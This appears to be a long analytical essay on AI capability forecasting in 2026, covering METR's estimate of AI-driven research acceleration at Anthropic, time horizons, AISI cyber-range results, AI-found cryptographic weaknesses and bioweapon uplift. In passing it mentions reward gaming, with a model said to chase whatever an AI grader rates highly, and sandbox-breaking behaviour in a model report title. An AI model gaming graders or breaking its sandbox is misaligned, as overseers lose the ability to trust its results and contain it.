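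In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was about a decade away, partly because you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. Developers have since found ways around the problem. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's 2026 paper award by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

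Such a record may be all that a game or a week's project requires, but it is less clear that it can replace learning over a longer period. A saleswoman on her five-hundredth call has become better at selling and doesn't consult notes on the first 499, whereas a model with perfect notes has to read them, find the relevant ones and draw the right lesson again every time. The games of ARC-AGI-3 are too short to test this, and models still do badly on EBR-bench, the board-game test of learning from experience. Memory is therefore the best remaining candidate for a separate class, though it clearly limits models less than it did in 2025.

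### Physical work

If Moravec's paradox holds, physical work is separate from other abilities, and some current thinkers agree for other reasons. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a system must learn how the world behaves from something richer than text, such as video, before it can plan actions in it. In September 2026, according to the magazine Alliancy, he was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

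Specialised robots already do some of this work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Production lines are among the most orderly physical settings, and a failure rate of one in 25 would be high in a kitchen.

A result from a general model bears more directly on LeCun's claim. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 got substantially better at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On RoboDojo, a simulation of a two-armed robot, it beat other general models and most systems built specifically for robots. If physical skill were separate from other abilities, gains without training would be surprising. However, Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out training on similar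 tasks, and the simulation lacks real-world hazards such as slippery floors. Ethan Mollick, a professor who tried the model before its release, still leaves physical work out of his definition of AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he counts only intellectual tasks done on a computer, and even by that standard he calls the model "almost" AGI.

### New ideas

Many people think a machine trained on existing text would acquire originality last. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argues more broadly that they do poorly on anything too unlike their training data. In September he disputed that Astra was AGI, and he would predict failures like the one on the Witness game with unfamiliar rule combinations. Mathematics has become the hardest area to reconcile with his position, because a proof of an open problem cannot have been in the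 training data.

AI has improved very quickly at mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that five years ago researchers at OpenAI celebrated when a model scored 55% on school problems on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

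Whether these results can be trusted depends mainly on whether they come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Many of the 722 manuscripts do, and OpenAI cautions that the rest could contain errors. The Riemann proof also exists in Lean, and Zvi reports that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody could have read the first version, but because Lean checks the proof, people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, which takes a few lines for the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so official recognition will come late even if everything is correct.

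A correct proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so the result isn't evidence of what the model could do by itself. Some other achievements seem to owe more to stamina than to invention. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two physics problems. In one, Fable 5.2 finished, largely on its own, a black hole calculation that people had begun in 2003 and abandoned as too laborious. By Faisal's account, ARC Prize takes a similar view of the mathematics. It thinks models can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally, and it sees the remaining weakness as an "invention gap".

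There is some evidence for such a gap. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding, from an exercise with expert teams, that its model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overrated minor variations on existing work. On ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks, the average score across 18 combinations of model and software fell from about 51 to 27 when the instructions gave only the aim and the data and left out the method. These figures come from Unizen AI, a company promoting a rival system. By the same account, the best score fell less steeply, from 72 to 52. If stronger models lose proportionally less when they have to find the method themselves, then finding it is probably a harder task on the same axis. (The two best scores may belong to different models, so this is only a hint.)

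Anyone who believes that new ideas need a separate ability has to say what would count as a new idea. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count, almost no human scientists meet the standard. A more defensible claim is that models can answer hard questions but cannot yet tell which questions are worth asking. This fits Mint's explanation that models have progressed in mathematics because answers there are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes. No such signal exists for whether a question is worth asking.

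### Why there is always a test that models fail

ARC Prize says its series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. After the 2025 contest, ARC-AGI-2 was unbeaten, and ARC Prize said new ideas were still needed. That test is now nearly saturated, and ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4, a test of invention, for early 2027. The series therefore always contains a test that models fail, however fast they improve.

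The same selection happens across the whole field without anyone planning it. Imagine 100 tests that all depend on one ability and differ only in difficulty. Models have passed 60, are making progress on 15 and score near zero on 25. People offer prizes for those 25, write articles about them and use them to argue that machines fundamentally lack something. Someone who knew only those tests would conclude that models were missing a separate ability, even though all 100 tests depend on the same one. A few years later, models have passed most of the 25, and researchers have replaced them with harder tests.

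There is also a bias in the other direction. The essay on AGI timelines quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's remark that the really hard problems for AI tend not to be the ones benchmarks measure. A test needs tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score, and these are also the easiest tasks for developers to train on. AI systems' success on three ARC tests in a row is good evidence about abilities that fit into such a test. It is much weaker evidence about managing a team for a year, which no benchmark has ever tested.

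Near-zero scores at the launch of ARC-AGI-4 will provide very little information, because ARC Prize would not release a test that current models could pass. As with EBR-bench, it will be more informative to see whether the first models to improve already lead on general indexes and whether they improve before anyone has had time to train on the format.

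## AI research: tasks that can be checked and tasks of judgment

AI research is one of the few ordinary jobs that count as a dangerous capability. If models do much of the work of building their successors, new generations may arrive faster and faster, bringing other dangerous abilities that nobody has prepared for. A program can score some research tasks within minutes, such as making training code run faster. Other tasks take judgment, such as choosing which idea to pursue, and it may be months before anyone knows whether the choice was good. If tasks of judgment form a separate class, models could become excellent at the tasks a program can score and stay poor at the ones that take judgment.

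In November 2026, METR published two reports that together cover tasks that can be checked and tasks of judgment. One measured how fast Anthropic's research is moving, and the other tested what public models can do.

### A threshold measured in speed

Most danger thresholds describe something a model can do, such as breaking into well-protected systems. But the AI research threshold in Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, describes an effect, a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts this threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's pace.

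Models can have this effect long before they can replace researchers. METR (2026) made that point in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated research. METR thought the case did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The case also relied on a staff survey, which METR considered poor evidence about the risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

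Claiming that AI progress has doubled in speed requires a measure that works for both old and new models, such as a capability index. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Anyone with the scores can compare how fast they rose before and after a given date. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year after it, progress on that scale became 1.9 times as fast.

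Forecasters usually hope to use an index's level to estimate how close a dangerous ability is. Here, a steeper slope is treated as evidence that such an ability is already having an effect, but other causes, such as more staff or better data, could also steepen it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

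METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Readers can check little of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable,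 but the redactions leave the public case resting largely on the index.

The slope of the index depends on which models go into it. Anthropic's own estimate, in the documentation of its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Naam thinks much of the acceleration visible in public came from Anthropic catching up with the leaders.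 A company that is behind can improve quickly without any help from AI by adopting methods others have already worked out.

The objection about units, from *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, applies to the ratio of two slopes as well.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 means AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. This conflicts less with METR's view than it seems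 to, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But it makes the 80% look like the least well-supported number in the public version.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate of how much AI helps them. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because individual productivity is different from how fast the company as a whole works.

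Suppose AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would be only twice as fast. So a twelvefold gain on some tasks is compatible with METR's overall figure if much of the work still depends on people.

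### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appears to have been crossed already. Zvi quotes her as basing this on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, and she did not present it as METR's official finding. METR's formal review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more cautious. METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

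In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (KSL, 2026).

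In November McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised a further report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

All of these estimates are far too uncertain to distinguish "not yet 2" from "about 2". An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2, and a calculation that comes to 1.97 is too close to 2 to show which side the company is on. A threshold defined by a slope can also be detected only months after the faster research begins, because several models must come out before anyone can tell a steeper line from one unusually good release.

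### How time horizons work

METR lists the index's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. Its second report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), updates METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, and adds tasks that no program can score.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined the measure. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then lets a model attempt the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

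P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β is the slope, and H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the item response curve again, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. The advantage over an index is that difficulty is measured by timing people rather than inferred from which models fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

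Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and β is 0.69. It then succeeds on 50% of 40-hour tasks, 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is 10 hours, a quarter of its horizon at 50% success. Neither horizon is the time the model spends working, which may be much shorter.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the rise in the time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of METR's hardest tasks. The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that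 take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human times. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also multiplies all the horizons by a common factor, which doesn't change their growth rate.

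ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier tasks. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than 3.6 months.

Time horizons and the capability index agree well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, this implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. A single factor driving both would explain this agreement, but both measures consist mainly of tasks with checkable results. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". The agreement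 is therefore weak evidence about how models perform on tasks of judgment.

### Where models fell short

The tasks of judgment in the new report come from AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers assessed the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, METR staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

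Surprisingly, the models that completed week-long software projects could not produce one useful test. Designing an evaluation takes a lot of programming, which they do well, but it also requires deciding what is worth measuring, guessing how a model might cheat, and noticing when a task no longer tests what it was meant to. Good programming would not make up for testing the wrong thing, just as in the product form of item response theory, strength in one skill does not make up for weakness in another.

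A score of zero is hard to interpret by itself, because research groups also discard many human proposals, and "useful to METR" is a demanding standard for a group that has designed evaluations for years. The philosophical task depends on someone deciding which scores for an argument are right, so a model with sensible but unusual opinions could lose points for disagreeing.

### Why training favours checkable work

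Most recent gains in coding and mathematics come from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. If the task is to fix a software bug, the developer can run a thousand attempts and have a test program identify the successful fixes within minutes. This scoring takes little compute and is nearly always right.

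When the task is to choose a research direction, a single attempt may take a team six months. The result is still a poor measure of the choice, because a good idea can fail through bad luck and a bad one can produce a publishable result. Running a thousand attempts would be impractical. Developers can instead train on ratings of the proposals from people or another model, but this rewards whatever impresses the rater, which may not be what makes research succeed.

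Recent models show signs of this. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, based partly on other users' complaints, but it fits the theory. If it is right, one ability got worse, or at best stood still, while others improved.

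Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are easy. The fourth, WeirdML, tests models without outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration there. With that reservation, this pattern also looks more like a contingent world than a deep one.

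### A separate class or a lag

The best evidence that judgment merely lags is METR's rating of the evaluation designs. A year ago models were "clearly below the bar", whereas newer ones such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". If judgment did not improve with general ability, these ratings should have stayed flat. The improvement seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but presumably a design can be acceptable without being one that METR would want to use. Two verbal labels are not enough to estimate a rate of progress, however, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

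An earlier METR experiment used a task that needs both kinds of ability, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can check the result with a clock, but finding an improvement means choosing which ideas to try, and two leading contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a version that was already highly tuned.

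GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no gains that held up when checked. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. They were cheaper than people on small budgets, but the best model lost that advantage at about $3,300. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. So the newer models improved here too, and their remaining weakness was much like the one in METR's later tests. Part of the gain may have come from better programming, which makes an idea more likely to work.

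Tasks of judgment seem more likely to lag behind checkable tasks than to form a separate class. Judgment appears to improve as models become more capable, even though developers have no good way to train it directly. But if general ability contributes only weakly to judgment (a low loading, in factor analysis), the gap will widen every year even as both improve, and a forecaster who assumed a fixed lag of, say, 18 months could be badly wrong. Researchers could measure the strength of the link by having people rate many models on the same tasks of judgment and adjusting the ratings for release date.

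### Real work

Internal company data suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed on real tasks of different lengths, and Naam calculates horizons at 80% success of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the capability index were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

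Some of this discrepancy arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster. A full tenfold correction would still leave factors of three and four unexplained. The remainder may arise because real work often has vague instructions, and the result has to fit in with what colleagues are doing. Employees also choose which tasks to give the models. If they choose harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate will understate progress.

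Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continued, the gap between the two horizons would widen, as a low loading on the shared factor implies. But at METR's rate, four months should contain little more than one doubling, and a change in the kind of tasks employees assigned could hide it. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, and Newsroom America notes that experts disagree about what the difference means.

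The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, offers a broader check by testing models on paid remote work outside AI companies. It gives them projects that freelancers had completed for clients in fields such as design, architecture and video, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the results. At launch, when GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three hours, the best system passed on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the projects had taken people longer than three hours, so length explains some of the failures. The result is too old to describe the models of late 2026, but it shows that models could succeed on checkable tasks and still rarely produce finished work that a client would accept.

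Anthropic could reach its threshold even if its models have weak judgment, because its researchers can supply the judgment themselves. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. People choose the direction and models do the checkable work faster, which could be enough to double the pace of research. Going much further would be harder if people still had to supply the judgment, because the work that AI does not speed up would take a growing share of the total time. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it says it is not confident in this conclusion.

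## Cyberattack ability

Developers can usually check easily whether a cyberattack has worked, so they can train and test models on cyberattacks much as they do on coding. If checkable abilities rise together, the ability to attack computer networks should have risen along with general ability. It did, and in the spring of 2026 it rose faster than its earlier trend.

### How AISI measures it

The fullest public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems.

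AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of short, self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. An exercise's length is the time a human expert would need, and AISI calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This is METR's time horizon applied to cyber work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

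AISI timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but it leads AISI to underestimate what the newest ones can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

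The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated company network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. The best-known range has 32 steps and would take people about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

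In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so it was probably better than the earlier version.

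These ranges don't test stealth, which is important in a real attack. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside. An intruder with no stealth would do well, so AISI has so far mainly measured skill at finding flaws. AISI says its results don't show how models would do against defended systems, and it is building ranges with active defences.

### The cyber trend and the general trend

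In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The general measures had similar rates:

| Measure | Doubling time of the horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|
| Cyber exercises, AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 months |
| Cyber exercises, AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months |
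| Software tasks, AISI's calculation from METR's results | 4.2 months |
| Implied by growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.3 months |

(The last row uses the rule of thumb, cited by Naam, that five index points equal one doubling.) In hindsight, the general trends were a better guide to the pace of cyber progress in late 2025 than AISI's cyber results, as one would expect if a common factor drives both general and cyber progress. But software work is close to cyber work anyway, and AISI fitted its trend to a small number of models. Leaving out any one of them changes the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

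Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both of AISI's trends. If Sonnet 4.5 was typical of the best models of September 2025, doubling every 4.7 months would, by a rough calculation, have brought the horizon to about 40 minutes by April 2026. But Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six exercises that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them, and solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

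Six exercises are a small sample, and they may happen to suit models. AISI says it can't yet tell whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Gary Marcus has pointed out that Mythos was close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster watching only the index would have seen an ordinary new release in April, while AISI saw the model do something no model had done before. Both can be correct because a complete attack takes a series of steps and failing at one can end it, so a model close to trend can still be the first to complete them all.

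Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, that the steps are independent, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. Four successive models each gain exactly one unit of general ability:

| Ability | Success on one step | Average steps completed | Success on all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 77% | 3 | 0.02% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 3.2 | 96% | 18 | 28% |
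| 4.2 | 98.5% | 25 | 62% |

Ability rises in a straight line across the models, and the average number of steps completed roughly does too. The success rate on the whole attack stays near zero for the first two models and then rises sharply with the third. Anyone who recorded only complete attacks would report a breakthrough with the third model, even though ability rose no more from the second model to the third than from the first to the second.

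The real steps were probably not equally hard. In this simplified version, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about one attempt in five, but Opus 4.6 never finished. Perhaps a few hard steps late in the attack kept stopping it. That would make the jump even more abrupt, since a model that became able to do those steps could then complete the rest.

An index alone would therefore not have predicted when a complete attack would happen, because the forecast also required the difficulty of the range, which couldn't be estimated without any complete attempts. The step counts were more useful because they showed that Opus 4.6 got halfway on average. With general ability still rising, that was good reason to expect a complete attack soon.

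This explanation works less well for the time horizons. AISI already allows for the difficulty curve when it calculates them, so steady progress should make the horizons double at a steady rate, but the two models broke that pattern too. One possible reason is that long tasks are barely harder for these models than medium ones. In METR's formula, the slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If a new model gains 0.69 in the exponent on every task, its horizon doubles when β is 0.69 but grows eightfold when β is 0.23. AISI cannot tell which value of β is closer to the truth, because its longest exercise takes 12 hours and the models' reliability has not clearly begun to fall by then.

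### Did training in coding do it?

Cyber ability could instead have risen as a by-product of training models to be coding agents. Attacking a network involves reading unfamiliar code, typing commands, and keeping to a plan for hours. Developers train models heavily in all three because customers pay for coding agents. If this explains the rise, whatever the general index measures had little to do with it. This explanation is close to Thomson's theory, in which two tests correlate because they use some of the same skills.

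When Epoch AI analysed the data behind the index, agent tasks stood out in a second component, "Claudiness", on which Claude models scored highest. If cyberattacks depend on the same skills, a Claude model should be better at them than its index value suggests, and Mythos Preview was. GPT-5.5 fits this explanation less well. It also beat the cyber trend, although OpenAI's models were at the opposite end of that component in 2025. OpenAI may have put more effort into agents since then.

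METR's software results are another imperfect check on whether better coding caused the cyber jump. If it did, one might expect a similar jump on software tasks, but when AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's series, the doubling time only fell from 4.2 months to 4. This is weak evidence against the coding explanation, because a single model can do little to change such a trend. METR's tasks at the time were also nearly too easy for the best models, so a larger jump might not have registered.

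AISI's experiments with longer attempts fit the coding explanation somewhat better. On the cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that recent models gain disproportionately from a higher limit. Training on long agent tasks should have this effect, because it teaches a model to keep making progress instead of repeating itself. But a more capable model might also make better use of a long attempt without such training.

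A cleaner test would compare models with the same index value and release date but different coding scores, to see which are better at cyberattacks. Until someone does this, I would not put much weight on either explanation alone. Both may be true, with general ability setting the overall pace and training in coding determining which models exceed it. Neither explanation makes cyberattack ability a separate class, but they suggest different warning signs. If coding is the main driver, a company that concentrates on agents could produce a dangerous model whose general index value is still on trend.

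### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

AISI knew that its ranges had a solution because it built them. Later in the year, AI produced a security surprise in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, where nobody could know in advance whether there was a solution to find. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office issued a joint statement on the subject. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some of the cryptography in current use. The agencies did not say which systems were affected.

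Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement giving some of the details (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

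Official descriptions of the danger differ in tone. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA as calling the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", but according to the joint statement, they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true if the danger is a few years off. An adversary can also store encrypted data today and read it once a method exists.

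Most of the important details are still secret, including the methods, the exact dates and the cost of an attack. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the discoveries. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports his advice to treat anything that relies on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very widely used methods, as affected. His advice is about what to replace and doesn't establish that anyone has broken either method.

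VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, without naming his sources, that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is better evidence that they take the matter seriously.

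### Whether any benchmark gave warning

The companies' statement does not name any benchmark that predicted the discoveries. It says that, before release, the companies test models' cryptographic abilities directly. If VandeHei is right that the relevant mathematics progressed much faster than the companies expected, then even people who could see every internal score did not forecast that pace.

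There were looser signs. The US government connected the discoveries with general mathematical ability. PJ Media's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) quotes its remark that the latest models can solve "some of the most complex and previously unsolved problems" in mathematics. A more specific sign came in July, when Anthropic disclosed that it had used Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", some of which would break cryptography in use. He wrote this a week before the official statements but months after the companies had begun talking to the government, so it's hard to say how much he inferred from general progress and how much he had heard as rumour.

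In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi concludes that AI will gain abilities nobody anticipated. That is a little too strong for this case, because the companies were testing for this ability. But they had no way to predict which systems would turn out to be weak, or when.

A general index cannot predict whether a model will find an undiscovered weakness in an encryption system, even if codebreaking ability depends entirely on the common factor, because nobody knows how hard the weakness would be to find or whether one exists.

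Anthropic's work on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods, illustrates the problem. On 30 November it published four papers with results from unreleased Claude models. The papers are unrelated to the secret discoveries. One describes a quantum algorithm that would in theory attack some of the problems behind two post-quantum standards faster than known methods, but only with keys far larger than anyone uses. The other three raised Anthropic's confidence in a related family of lattice methods. Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer.

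Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that a review group of cryptographers expects improvements to the quantum attack soon, but does not know whether any could make it efficient enough to break the standards themselves.

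## Help with biological weapons

Researchers can't test a model's help with a biological weapon from start to finish, the way AISI can test a cyberattack by letting a model attack a network it has built. Making a biological weapon would be illegal and dangerous, and much of the work happens in a laboratory rather than on a computer, so a language model can only advise the person doing it. Researchers therefore measure parts of the process and infer the rest. In two such measurements in 2025, models beat experts on a written virology test but gave novices in a laboratory no clear help in finishing the work.

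### The chain from knowledge to harm

To do harm with a pathogen, someone would have to learn what to do, make a plan, obtain materials and a place to work, succeed in the laboratory, and use the result. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, stresses that every step must succeed. If there were seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Olvera concludes that the overall odds stay extremely low even if AI helps with some steps. Excellent planning does not make up for failure in the laboratory, as in the product form of item response theory.

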